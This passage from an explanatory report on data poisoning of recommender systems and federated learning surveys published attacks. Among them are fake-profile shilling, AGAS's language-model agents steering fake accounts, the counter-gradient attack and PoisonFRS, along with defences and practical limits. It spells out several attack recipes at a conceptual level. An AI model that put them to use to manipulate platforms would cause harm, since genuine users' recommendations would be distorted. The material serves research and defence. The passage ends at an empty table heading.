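The effect was much smaller on a larger Amazon book dataset with 52,643 users. Against WRMF, the corresponding figures were 0.16%, 0.18% and 0.19%. If those rates hold for all users, 526 fake profiles put one of the targets in front of about 17 more people. The best combination that Xie and colleagues tested reached about 26.

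S-attack had reached an HR@10 of 44% on Yelp with the same ratio of 1%. The attacker's knowledge can't explain the gap, because in both tests the attacker had all the genuine data and the right type of model. The Amazon book catalogue was larger, with 91,599 items to Yelp's 25,229, but a more important reason may be how the models treat blank cells. The Yelp recommender learned only from ratings people had given. WRMF also learns from the blanks, treating each one as weak evidence that the person isn't interested.

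The earlier example with one-number embeddings shows how much this can matter. Ten fake profiles raised the predicted rating of a target item with five genuine ratings from 1.67 to 3.75, above the 2.00 predicted for a popular item with 500 genuine ratings of 2. Suppose each item also has 10,000 blanks, which count as ratings of 0 with a hundredth of the normal weight. The same ten profiles then raise the target's predicted rating only from 0.09 to 0.52, below the popular item's 1.66.

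Views and purchases provide only positive examples, so a platform that learns from them also needs negative ones. The small effects on Amazon books are therefore probably a better guide to such platforms than the Yelp results, although an operator may take its negative examples only from items that people saw and ignored.

### Agents that watch their own recommendations

The attacks described so far prepare all their fake profiles in advance. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes AGAS, an attack that uses language models to adjust the profiles as it runs. A coordinating agent manages a group of fake accounts over 18 rounds. In each round, some accounts rate ordinary items to see how the platform reacts, some build a normal-looking history, some promote the target and the rest do nothing. The coordinator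 checks the recommendations the accounts receive and changes the accounts' roles if the target stops rising or the platform seems to be ignoring their activity.

AGAS raised HR@10 for unpopular films from 0.18% to 4.0% against one form of matrix factorisation on MovieLens-100K, a set of 100,000 ratings. The best older attack reached 1.4%. On Netflix data, AGAS raised HR@10 from 0.06% to 1.8%. An attack took about 24 minutes and tens of thousands of tokens (the units of text that language models process), whereas some older methods need hours of training.

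Better language models made the attack stronger. The hit ratio was 2.2% with Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.5. But in the same comparison, two older agent-based attacks reached about 3.5% with Claude Opus 4.5, so the coordinator may contribute less than the main results suggest.

AGAS also needs more information than the recommendations its fake accounts receive. It takes genuine users' interactions as input, and against graph-based recommenders it looks for items that genuine users rated along with the target. The coordinator also tracks the target's average rank. A real shop might show each account only a few dozen products, so an attacker could not tell whether the target had moved from 9,000th place to 4,000th.

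AGAS doesn't reduce the number of accounts an attack needs either. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of fake users from 0.5% to 3% of the total, so an attacker would need 5,000 fake accounts on a platform with a million users to match their smallest test. Agents could make that many accounts cheaper to operate, but the attacker would still have to register them.

### Would the results hold on a real platform?

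In each of these experiments, the researchers added fake profiles to a public dataset, trained a recommender on it and counted the hits. None of the experiments involved a working platform. Mao and colleagues say their results show a risk under the conditions they tested and are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms.

The attackers in these tests usually had a lot of data. In the IndirectAD experiments, they had the histories of half the users. Mao and colleagues defend this by saying that Amazon and Steam data are publicly available, and Huang and colleagues note that anyone can write a program to collect public ratings from sites such as Amazon and Yelp. That argument is weaker for a video app, where outsiders can't see what each person watched. Mao and colleagues accept that their attack might transfer less well if the attacker had to use data from an unrelated platform.

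Mao and colleagues compared IndirectAD with only one other poisoning method, the attack by Tang and colleagues. That attack scored zero on the books data, which makes IndirectAD look like a breakthrough. In a later test with the same data and recommender, but randomly chosen target users, the older attack reached 0.31% with ten profiles, compared with 0.74% for IndirectAD. With five profiles the figures were 0.15% and 0.19%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Mao and colleagues say they chose this attack because it fits the same conditions, and that comparisons with other kinds of attack would depend on each one's assumptions. But the S-attack results from 2020 contradict their statement that earlier attacks needed at least 1% of users.

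The experiments also leave out most of what a platform does to prevent abuse. Nobody had to register an account, get past a limit on registrations from one device or keep up believable activity for weeks. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a low poisoning ratio reduces the number of profiles an attacker needs but removes none of these obstacles. An attacker who expects to lose half the accounts before the next training run has to create twice as many.

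Some features of the experiments may make attacks look weaker than they are. Researchers often start by removing items with little activity, whose embeddings a few fake profiles can move furthest. Mao and colleagues, for example, dropped items with fewer than five interactions. The tests also stop after the model has been retrained on the fake data, so they leave out the feedback loop on a working platform. If some of the 12 or so readers who saw the target in the books test had bought it, the next model would have been trained on their purchases too.

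## How can a user bias the model while breaking no computational rule?

The fake profiles in the experiments above only supplied data, and the recommender did all the training. Some training methods leave part of the computation to users, who can then falsify their computations as well as their data. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022), Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues studied strategic users, account holders who choose their activity to influence what the model learns. They proved that, under certain conditions, false data alone can move a model as far as false computations can.

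For example, a shared model might be the average of numbers reported by eleven users. If ten honest users report 0, the eleventh must report 11 to raise the average to 1, because (10 × 0 + 11) / 11 = 1. Reporting 1 would raise it only to about 0.09. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so checking it would not reveal the manipulation.

### False data, a false model or a false gradient

In practice, a system learns each person's number from data. Farhadkhani and colleagues studied a version of federated learning in which each user's device trains a personal model. In each round of training, the server sends every device the current shared model. Each device fits its personal model to its owner's data while keeping it fairly close to the shared one. It then sends back a gradient, which the server can use to bring the shared model closer to the personal one. The server adds up the gradients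 and adjusts the shared model slightly.

In the example, a user's gradient is the shared value minus the user's own number. When the shared value is 1, each of the ten honest users sends a gradient of 1. Together these gradients would move the value back towards 0, so the eleventh user has to send −10 to hold it at 1. The table shows three ways to produce that −10.

| Attack | What the user falsifies | In the example | What the device then does honestly |
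|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The data | Records typical of someone whose number is 11 | Learns 11 and computes 1 − 11 = −10 |
| Model attack | The personal model | The number 11, whatever the data | Computes 1 − 11 = −10 |
| Gradient attack | The gradient | −10, whatever the model | Nothing |

A gradient attack gives the user the most freedom, because the user can change the false gradient each round in response to the server, but it is also the most likely to look suspicious. A user who poisons the data instead can disclose the whole dataset and prove that the personal model and every gradient follow from it.

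Cryptography can make such proofs routine. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) points to zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Each device could prove that its inputs lie in the permitted range and that its updates follow from a dataset it committed to at the start. This would stop false models and false gradients, but it would not stop a user from crafting the dataset itself. Digital signatures have a similar limit, since they prove which account supplied a record but not why.

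When one operator collects the raw data and does all the training, users don't submit models or gradients that they could falsify, but they can still poison the data. Farhadkhani and colleagues give recommenders as the typical case, where the data are what people view, like and share. They add that when no correct answer exists, a strategic user can always claim that their data are sincere, and an operator who discards unusual data may be discarding a minority's views.

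### Computational rules, terms of service and the law

A computational rule is a condition that the software checks or a calculation that it must perform. For example, a rating must lie between 1 and 5, and a gradient must be computed correctly from the data. A strategic user can obey every computational rule and still break the terms of service, which are the user's contract with the platform, and the law, which applies whatever the contract says.

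Suppose a woman likes fifty gardening videos she has no interest in, hoping her neighbours will see more of them. She probably breaks no rule of any kind. If she does the same through 500 fake accounts on a platform that bans them, she breaks its terms, and the operator may close them. If a seller uses such accounts to post invented reviews, consumer law may apply as well. The recommender learns from the activity in the same way in all three cases.

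People can disagree about whether this counts as a flaw, as a dispute at Twitter (now X) shows. The company published part of its recommendation code at the end of March 2023. On 1 April a developer, Federico Andres Lois, reported on the code-hosting site GitHub that groups of accounts could damage someone's standing on the platform. Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE* (2023) quotes him describing this as "coordinated hurting of account reputation without recourse". If many accounts unfollowed, muted, blocked or reported the same person, that person's reputation score fell and the recommender showed their posts less often.

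MITRE, a non-profit organisation, added the problem to its public catalogue of software flaws two days later. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023) classifies it as a denial of service, the category for attacks that make something unavailable. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), a Spanish copy of the entry, gives the severity as 7.5 out of 10, or "high". The detailed rating from NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists a high effect on availability and none on data integrity. That fits an attack in which every block is real and the software counts each one correctly.

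Twitter rejected the classification. In June 2023 MITRE marked the entry as disputed and added the company's reply that it was "a conscious design decision" to let people mute, block and report, and to let this affect the ranking. The Knight First Amendment Institute gave a good argument for using such signals when it welcomed the high weight that the 2023 formula gave to predicted negative feedback: users could improve their feeds by showing the system what they didn't want. But this mainly justifies changing the feed of the person who gives the feedback, and Lois complained that a group could reduce what everyone else saw of an account.

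It is unclear how much harm anyone did this way. MITRE's description says attackers exploited the problem in March and April 2023, but an assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to the same record in 2025 lists exploitation as "none". The record cites Lois's report, the code, a blog post and several tweets, but no measurement of how far an account's reach fell. CyberScoop's *Twitter’s recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds* describes one of the claims, from a pseudonymous user who said that botnets and activists were "crushing accounts" and suggested counting only reactions from accounts with a blue check.

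Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, replied by asking who was behind the botnets and offering a million-dollar bounty "if convicted". His reply is compatible with the company's later position, because people who run botnets may break the terms of service or the law even if the software works as its designers intended.

The entry describes a fall in a reputation score and doesn't mention training, so the case isn't a clear example of data poisoning. It is still relevant because the false signals came through buttons that the platform gave to everyone. X's later home-feed rule limits the effect of such signals without removing the buttons.

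### A shared model and a personal model for each user

The equivalence theorem concerns a system that chooses all its models together, by minimising

Loss = Σ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + λ Σ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²

Here Dₙ is user n's data, θₙ is that user's personal model and ρ is the shared model. Lₙ measures how badly the personal model fits the user's data. The second part penalises distance between the personal models and the shared one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The shared model has no data of its own, so with a squared penalty, the loss is lowest when it is the average of the personal models, as in the example. A user with little data gets a personal model close to the shared one, while a user with a lot of data can get one that depends little on it. As λ becomes very large, all the models merge into one ordinary model without personalisation.

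The theorem requires the system to be responsive to each user. Suppose every honest user has a preferred model and produces data by answering random questions according to that model, perhaps with some noise. With enough of this data, the system must, with high probability, learn a personal model very close to the preferred one, whatever data other people supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this condition "local PAC* learning", where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". They proved that personalised linear regression and logistic regression satisfy it.

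In the example, suppose λ is ½ and each record adds half of its squared error to the loss. If the shared value stays at 1 and all of an honest user's records show 0, a user with k records gets the personal number 1/(k + 1), which is 0.5 with one record, 0.09 with ten and 0.01 with 100. Each new record adds to the first part of the loss while the penalty keeps the same weight, so the user's records eventually outweigh it.

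This is reasonable in a personalised service, because otherwise active users would never get the model they prefer. But the system can't tell whether a preference is real, so a strategic user can fabricate the records of an imaginary person whose number is 11, and the system will learn 11 from them. If the ten honest users have enough data to stay at 0, one fabricated record raises the shared value to 0.52, ten raise it to 0.92 and 100 raise it to 0.99.

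### Turning a false gradient into false data

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved the equivalence by using the model attack as an intermediate step between false gradients and false data.

They began with a gradient attack that settles down, so that the false gradient approaches a fixed value g and the shared model approaches the target. They then looked for a fixed personal model that would honestly produce the gradient g at that point. With the squared penalty, this is

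personal model = target − g / (2λ)

In the example, g is −10, the target is 1 and λ is ½, so the personal model is 1 + 10 = 11. A user who always reports 11 therefore produces the same shared value as one who sends carefully chosen gradients.

The user can replace the false model with false data by answering many questions as the false model would. Because the system is responsive, it learns a personal model close to the false one. Most of this part of the proof shows that a small error in the personal model causes only a small error in the shared model.

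The reverse conversions are easier. A user could report the personal model that a dataset leads to instead of supplying the dataset, and could send the gradients that a personal model produces instead of reporting the model.

These steps prove the theorem for any data from the other users and any target for the shared model. A gradient attack that converges can bring the model to the target if and only if, for every margin of error, some dataset can bring it within that margin. The theorem requires each user's loss to be convex (roughly bowl-shaped) and the server's step size to be constant.

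The theorem implies that a user can cause the same harm with false data as with false gradients, without tampering with any machine. This weakens other researchers' argument that false gradients are an unrealistic threat, especially when the machines that compute them belong to trusted owners. Farhadkhani and colleagues also used the theorem to extend known limits on defences against false gradients to defences against false data.

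The theorem guarantees that a suitable dataset exists, but not that an outsider could find it. To know that 11 is the right number to report, the eleventh user must know that there are ten others and that they all hold 0. With 100 others holding 0, reporting 11 would raise the average only to about 0.11.

### Learning what to send from the model's movements

Farhadkhani and colleagues also devised the counter-gradient attack, which avoids this problem under federated learning. The server sends out the shared model in every round, so a user can see how it has changed. The user divides this change by the step size to get the sum of everyone's gradients, then subtracts their own gradient to get the sum of the others'. The user assumes that the others' sum will be about the same in the next round and chooses the gradient that would then bring the shared model exactly to the target.

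Suppose the shared value in the example starts at 0 and the step size is 0.02. In the first round the attacker sends −50, which moves the value to 1. In the second the attacker sends 0, because the others' gradients were zero in the previous round. This time the others' gradients add up to 10, so the value falls by 0.02 × 10, to 0.8. The attacker can now work out that the others sent 10 and responds with −20. The others send only 8, since the value is lower than before, and the value rises to 1.04. It then moves to 0.95 and 1.02 before settling at 1, while the attacker's gradient settles at −10.

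Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the attack always reaches its target if the penalty is squared and the step size is small enough. In their tests, the attack failed against an unsquared penalty, which limits the size of each user's gradient.

Someone who only watches and likes videos can't run this attack on a centrally trained recommender, because the operator doesn't send out its model after every training step. The attacker would have to guess what other users' data look like and test the attack on a substitute model. The theorem shows that false data could be as effective as a false gradient, but the attacker lacks the information needed to choose either.

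### One extreme record, or many ordinary ones

In linear regression, each record consists of a query and a numerical answer, and the model predicts the answer by multiplying the query by its own numbers. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that a strategic user can bring the shared model to any target with a single record. In the example, the record has the query 10 and the answer 111. The system learns a personal number of 11, because the record pulls the number upwards exactly as hard as the penalty pulls it down towards the shared value of 1. (The formula in the paper gives 109 because of an apparent sign error, and that answer would bring the shared value to only about 0.98.)

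Such a record would be easy to spot, because its query has to grow in proportion to the number of users N and its answer in proportion to N². Farhadkhani and colleagues accept that basic outlier detection could flag it, but note that the user can replace it with about N² records whose queries are of ordinary size. In the example, 100 records with the query 1 and the answer 11.1 have the same effect as the single record. The queries no longer stand out, but the answers still do, since everyone else's answer is 0.

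The size or number of records needed to bias the model grows quickly with the number of users. Against a million honest users who firmly hold 0, the single record would need a query of a million and an answer of about a trillion. The user could instead submit about a trillion records, each with a query of 1 and an answer of just over a million. A shop that accepts ratings from 1 to 5 would reject those answers.

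Many people on a real platform, however, have little data, so they resist the attacker less. If each of the ten honest users has only one record, their personal numbers rise to 0.5 when the shared value is 1, and the eleventh user needs a personal number of 6 instead of 11. Users with no data don't resist, because their personal models follow the shared one. An attacker therefore has to outweigh only the active users, who may be a small part of the total.

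### The test on handwritten digits

Classification is closer to a like button than linear regression is, because each answer has to come from a fixed list. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested their attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each. A strategic user wanted the shared model to read each digit as the next one up, with 9 read as 0.

The researchers used the counter-gradient attack to find a suitable false gradient and converted it into a false personal model. To teach the system this model, they constructed images for which it gave each digit a probability of about 10%. These images are informative because they show where the model's boundaries between digits lie. Random images with the model's labels would also work in principle, but it might take a great many of them.

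With 2,000 crafted images, equal to 3.3% of the 60,000 honest ones, the attack made the shared model relabel the digits as intended.

The attack is less practical than it looks from these numbers. Many of the crafted images had pixel values outside the valid range for a real image, so a simple input check would have caught them. When the researchers forced every pixel into that range in another test, the attack still worked, but it took around 100,000 images to overcome only two honest users.

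Each crafted image was also labeled with a probability for every digit, whereas an ordinary label names a single digit. To convey the same information with ordinary labels, a user would have to submit each image many times. Farhadkhani and colleagues expect the amount of data the user needs to grow in proportion to the number of other users.

Training converged slowly, so the researchers started it near the result they expected. The test therefore supports the prediction about where training would end up, but it doesn't show that an ordinary run would get there in a reasonable time.

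### Neural networks

The theorem doesn't cover most models that recommenders use. It excludes even matrix factorisation, because multiplying two sets of learned embeddings makes the loss non-convex. Deep neural networks also fail the responsiveness condition as Farhadkhani and colleagues define it. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its predictions, so a user has no single preferred set of parameters for the system to recover.

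The theory can still apply to the last layer of a network if the earlier layers stay fixed. Farhadkhani and colleagues attacked the last layer of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They crafted the lists of numbers that the last layer receives, rather than images. A real attacker would have to find images that produce those numbers, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult.

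They also didn't test a recommender, where a user has less freedom to craft data. A person on a video app has to choose from the videos on offer and react to them in the ways the app allows, and can't invent a video with whatever embedding the attack requires.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) extended the approach to whole neural networks in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. They started with a harmful gradient and searched for images whose gradient was as close to it as possible. An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image contains only 3,072 numbers and a network usually has far more parameters. With a basic training method, poisoned images making up 1% of the data caused three out of four training runs to break down.

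The attack failed to make the model unusable when the researchers used Adam, a popular training method that normalises the size of each step. Even with 20% poisoned data, the model's best accuracy fell only from 67% to about 62%, although training took much longer to reach that level. With Adam, false gradients from 1% of the sources reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing. The attackers also had far more access than a platform's users do, since they knew the model's parameters and crafted new images at every training step.

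*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a more restricted attack, which comes closer to what a user of a recommender can do. The attacker can't create or change images but can change some of their labels, much as a user can't choose what the feed shows but can choose what to like. In each round, the attacker calculates which label changes would turn the gradient furthest from its original direction and makes as many as the limit allows. Changing 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. For a given number of changes, the attack could do more damage when the attacker had more examples to choose from. But the attacker again saw the model and the gradients in every round.

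Both papers study attacks that ruin a model altogether. Someone who wants to promote a video needs the recommender to keep working well, so these results don't show that a user could steer a neural recommender towards a chosen target.

### Are false gradients worse after all?

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) concludes from the equivalence that, in the settings it covers, protecting training from false data is as hard as protecting it from false gradients. Later research has tested this idea on robust learning methods, which are designed to limit the effect of a minority of bad data or participants. These methods replace the sum or average of the gradients with something less sensitive to extreme values.

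*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) adds support for the idea by comparing participants who can only corrupt their data with Byzantine participants, who may send anything at all. If f of n participants are bad, false data alone can cause an error proportional to f/n and to a measure of how much the honest participants' gradients differ. A known robust method keeps the error to the same order even against Byzantine participants. By this measure, protecting against false gradients as well as false data does not increase the order of the error. The result covers some non-convex losses, but probably not those of most deep networks.

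*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) finds, by contrast, that plain averaging is about as good as any method can be when attackers can falsify only labels and the participants' data differ enough. Robust methods sometimes do worse under these conditions. A defence designed for arbitrary gradients may therefore be the wrong choice against users who can only misreport their preferences.

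Boudou and colleagues present the most direct challenge. They point out that the 2022 theorem covers only plain averaging, and that the 2024 result concerns how well a model fits the honest participants' existing data. They studied how much worse a model does on new data, using a robust method that averages the n − f gradients that agree best with one another. When at least a third of the participants are bad, they proved that false gradients can cause a larger error than any false data. Up to a constant, the ratio of the two errors is at least

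(n − f) / √(f(n − 2f))

With 15 participants, this expression equals 2 when five are bad and about 3 when seven are bad.

The difference arises because Byzantine participants can watch the training and react. In the proof, they send values just moderate enough for the robust method to accept, and they change these values if a single honest record changes. People who poison data have to commit to a dataset before training starts, and their gradients have to be computed from that dataset.

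The equivalence can therefore fail when the operator uses robust learning and the attacker has to choose the data in advance. This is consistent with the 2022 theorem, which lets the attacker choose a dataset already knowing everyone else's data. Boudou and colleagues have no comparable proof for cases where fewer than a third of the participants are bad, which includes the poisoning ratios of 5% or less in most recommender experiments. But in their simulations with 15 participants, false gradients did more harm than the worst false data even when only one participant was bad.

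## Why does central collection expose the training pipeline, and are the alternatives safer?

When one operator collects everyone's raw activity and trains the model, that model still depends on what users supply. The argument that central collection exposes the training pipeline has four premises:

- The operator computes correctly, so any manipulation has to come in with the data.
- Anyone with an account can add to the interaction log.
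- Preferences have no correct answer that the operator could check them against.
- One model serves everyone, so one account's activity can change what other people see.

If all of this is true, a stranger can use fake activity to change other people's recommendations, and even a perfect audit of the operator's software would find nothing wrong.

The premise about preferences is strongest for likes and views, because nobody can check whether a stranger enjoyed a video. By contrast, if someone labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, another person can look at the picture and correct the label. A purchase can be partly checked, because the payment either went through or didn't, but sellers can buy their own products. The premise about the shared model holds to varying degrees. Strangers' accounts couldn't affect a recommender that used only a person's own history and descriptions of the items,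 but that recommender couldn't learn that people who watch cooking videos also like videos about sharpening knives.

Open accounts, preferences that can't be checked and a shared model can all exist when the data stay on people's phones. Only trust in the operator's computation is closely tied to central collection, and that trust makes an attacker's job harder. In the framework of Farhadkhani and colleagues, a single machine holding all the data could minimise exactly the same loss as federated training. The same false dataset would then lead to the same shared model either way.

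### One false view, from the account to the feed

Suppose an attacker wants the knife-sharpening video to appear in the feeds of people who watch the cooking video, and uses fake accounts to watch both videos.

When an attacker registers an account, the operator can verify the email address or phone number and check that the device isn't already tied to dozens of other accounts. It can't easily check that two accounts belong to different people. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) reports that underground merchants sold Hotmail accounts for $0.004 to $0.03 each and phone-verified Google accounts for $0.03 to $0.50. At those prices, a thousand phone-verified accounts would have cost between $30 and $500, not counting the work of keeping them active. Operators do catch many fake accounts. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite Facebook's removal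 of around 6 billion in 2019.

The app sends the server a message for each view. The server can check that the account is logged in, that the video exists and that enough time has passed for the view to be possible. It can also request confirmation from the phone's operating system that the app is unmodified, which stops crude scripts. But a real phone running the unmodified app passes all these checks even if nobody is watching the screen.

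Access controls can prevent anyone from altering a view once it is logged, but they protect false entries as well as true ones.

The operator can best filter out poisoned data when it selects rows for training, because each row still belongs to an identifiable account. It can drop duplicates, limit how many rows one account contributes and leave out accounts that look automated. But these checks rely on patterns of activity, so they may miss a fake account that watches two related videos and a few popular ones, as many real accounts do.

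After retraining, the operator can check that the code ran as intended and that the model predicts well on rows held back for testing, but these checks can miss poisoning because the test rows usually come from the same log as the training rows. If fake accounts watched the two videos together in the training rows, others may have done the same in the test rows, and the model then scores well for predicting the fake activity. Training also merges everyone's activity into the embeddings, so nobody can tell from the knife video's list of numbers whose views produced it.

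Once the new model is in use, the operator can compare how people respond to it and to the old one. If genuine viewers watch the knife video when it appears, the poisoned model does better in the comparison. These genuine views also enter the log, and they remain there even if the operator later deletes the fake accounts.

### What an attacker can learn from outside and inside

An attacker also needs to know whether the false activity is working. On a public platform, they can check the feed from their own accounts. AGAS and AlignPoison both rely on this kind of feedback. Bestseller lists, play counts and trending pages provide more information. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) assumes that attackers can estimate how common each item is from statistics that organisations publish for transparency, research or regulatory compliance.

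Judging by the simulations of Yang and colleagues, an attacker who obtained a site's visit counts through a breach could achieve roughly three times as much exposure as one who had only the public recommendation lists.

A stolen interaction log would also reveal which users have similar tastes, which items have little genuine activity and what an ordinary history looks like. Most experiments assume the attacker knows these things. A partial leak might be enough, since the attacker in 2021 tests by Huang and colleagues did almost as well with 30% of the ratings as with all of them.

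*FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) cites the exposure of data on more than 500 million Facebook users to illustrate the danger of central storage. That leak consisted mainly of phone numbers and profile details, which would be little use for planning this kind of attack. The paper gives no example of anyone using a stolen log to poison a recommender, so this risk is plausible but undocumented.

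An employee who can read the log could plan an attack without breaching the system. An employee who can write to the log could add rows for people who don't exist, bypassing the checks on accounts and apps. An employee who can change the ranking weights doesn't need false data. In the last two cases, the operator's own systems are no longer trustworthy, and an audit could find the problem, although it would be useless against a strategic user.

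Federated learning limits what an insider can read, but someone still runs the server and distributes the app. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that an insider who could compromise a tenth or more of the devices through the app could probably control the server too.

### How raw logs help the operator

A central log of user activity could help an attacker plan, but it also helps the operator investigate. Suppose 300 accounts registered in the same week and watched the same five videos in the same order. Each history looks ordinary on its own, and only someone who can compare them will see the pattern.

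The operator can then delete the fake accounts' rows, restore a copy of the model from before the attack and retrain it. Comparing how often the poisoned and retrained models recommend the target shows roughly how much the fake accounts achieved. Some damage will remain, because genuine users may have watched the target after the poisoned model recommended it, but the operator can identify those views and decide whether to exclude them from the training data.

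Undoing an attack is harder in federated learning. The server would have to store every update from every device, and removing one account's updates wouldn't be enough. Honest devices computed their later updates from a model that the false updates had already changed, so the operator would need those devices to repeat the work. Some federated systems also encrypt the updates so that the server can decrypt only their sum, which prevents the operator from comparing accounts.

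### Poisoning a federated recommender

A typical federated recommender keeps each person's history and embedding on their phone, while the server sends out the item embeddings for training. Each phone returns changes to the embeddings of items its owner has used and of some randomly chosen ones. These changes therefore show the server which items a phone processed, but not which of them its owner used.

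Federated training still allows poisoning because it gives every participant a fresh copy of the item embeddings and lets them send back any change they like. Many researchers had expected it to prevent poisoning. *PipAttack* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) explains that the best attacks at the time required knowledge of other people's interactions, which no longer left their phones. Over the next few years, researchers found ways to exploit participants' access to the embeddings with less and less outside information.

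PipAttack makes the target item resemble popular ones. Recommenders tend to over-recommend popular items, and the embeddings of these items end up close together. The attacker uses public information, such as sales figures, to sort items into three levels of popularity, then trains a small neural network to recognise an item's level from its embedding. The malicious accounts send changes that move the target's embedding until the network classifies it as highly popular. They also raise the target's score for themselves, while keeping their changes similar to honest ones. With about 600 malicious accounts, or 10% of users, the attack put the least popular film in MovieLens-1M in everyone's top five. On Amazon data about phone accessories, 5% of users was enough.

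FedRecAttack instead estimates what genuine users like. On many platforms, a few interactions, such as likes and comments, are public. The attacker combines these with the item embeddings from the server to estimate each person's private embedding, then calculates the changes that would lift the target item just above the last item on each person's recommendation list. Rong and colleagues found that an attacker who knew 1% of the interactions in MovieLens-1M and controlled 3% of the users could put the target item in the top five for 97% of people. With no public interactions, the attack failed completely.

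Rong and colleagues also made one of the few comparisons between false gradients and false data. They tested two attacks that use only fake profiles, under the same conditions as Huang and colleagues (2021), where the attacker knew every interaction. The table shows the share of people whose top ten included the target on MovieLens-100K.

| Malicious users | Better fake-profile attack, all interactions known | FedRecAttack, 1% of interactions known |
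|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.07% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| 3% | 1.1% | 74% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 95% |

Being able to send false gradients did not help the attacker when 1% or fewer of users were malicious, but it helped enormously from 3%, even though the attacker knew far less about other users.

*Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for any information beyond the embeddings with an attack called PoisonFRS. The attacker first averages the embeddings of all items. Most items are unpopular, so the average resembles an unpopular item, and the five items least like it are probably popular. The attacker averages those five embeddings and multiplies the result by ten. In every round, each fake account sends whatever change would move the target item's embedding to that point. The fake accounts need no viewing history, real or invented.

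On Yelp data with 14,575 users, about seven fake accounts (0.05%) put the least popular item in the top five for 73% of genuine users. On MovieLens-20M, with 138,493 users, about 42 fake accounts did the same for 99%. Yin and colleagues also tested fake accounts that invented histories but computed their updates honestly. These accounts had no effect on any dataset at 0.1% of users, and at 0.5% their best hit ratio with ordinary averaging was 3%.

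### How general are these results?

A later test suggests that the success of PoisonFRS depends heavily on the recommender. In *Spattack*, Yan, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on a chosen group of users, such as older people who might buy health supplements. They ran the three earlier attacks against a federated recommender that uses a neural network to combine user and item embeddings. Malicious accounts made up 0.1% of the users on MovieLens-1M and 0.2% on two smaller datasets. The table shows the share of the chosen group whose top five recommendations included the target item.

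| Attack | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| PipAttack | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| FedRecAttack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoisonFRS | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Spattack | 100% | 100% | 100% |

FedRecAttack probably failed because it needs some knowledge of genuine users' interactions, and Yan and colleagues gave attackers none. PoisonFRS probably failed because it relies on a longer embedding producing a proportionately higher score, which happens when a model multiplies the user's and item's embeddings together but not when a neural network combines them. Even in the original tests, PoisonFRS had a low hit ratio without the multiplication by ten, so an operator might catch the attack by looking for unusually long embeddings.

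Spattack succeeded by creating two kinds of fake user. Some have used items associated with the chosen group, such as medicines and walking sticks, while others have used random items. The attack moves the target item towards the first kind of user and away from the second. On the three datasets, only 4% to 6% of people outside the group had the target item in their top five recommendations, which would make the attack less noticeable.

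*Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a different family of attacks with the same name, which aim to ruin a recommender rather than promote an item. These attacks exploit the fact that an item's embedding receives useful changes only from the phones of people who have used it. In the Steam data, 97% of games had fewer than 200 such users. An attacker with 5% of the accounts has about 197 accounts. If all of them send changes for a game with 30 genuine players, the false changes outnumber the genuine ones by more than six to one. A server that takes the median of the changes, a standard defence, will then choose a false one.

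In the main tests, making 3% of accounts malicious reduced various measures of accuracy by 47% to 98%. One version of the attack required no knowledge of honest users' updates, because every malicious account sent the same random noise. For each Steam user, the researchers mixed one game the person had played with 100 others. The recommender normally ranked the played game in the top five for 57% of people. The noise reduced this to 1.4%, below the 5% expected from guessing. Accounts that flipped the labels in their data but computed their updates honestly reduced it only to 48%.

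Obscure items are also easy to influence on a central platform, as the earlier examples with few genuine ratings showed. But a fake account on a central platform has to play or view an item to affect it directly, and the operator can count how many items each account has used. In the noise attack on Steam, by contrast, each fake phone sent changes for all 5,134 games. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tested a less conspicuous version, in which no malicious account changed more items than the most active honest user. This version still reduced the figure for Steam to 4.3%.

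### Is federated learning hard to poison in practice?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, who included researchers at Google, reached a much more reassuring conclusion about the federated systems that companies use in practice. They argued that earlier experiments assumed an unrealistically large number of attackers. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of the participants.

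Shejwalkar and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. One falsifies the data on a phone but leaves the app alone, and might control up to 0.1% of participants. The other breaks into the phone to send false updates, and might control up to 0.01%. The second attacker has to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, or run a network of hijacked phones without being caught, and also needs engineers to keep up with changes to the app. The researchers point out that people with these skills could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

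The table shows the effect on accuracy when the server took a plain average of the updates.

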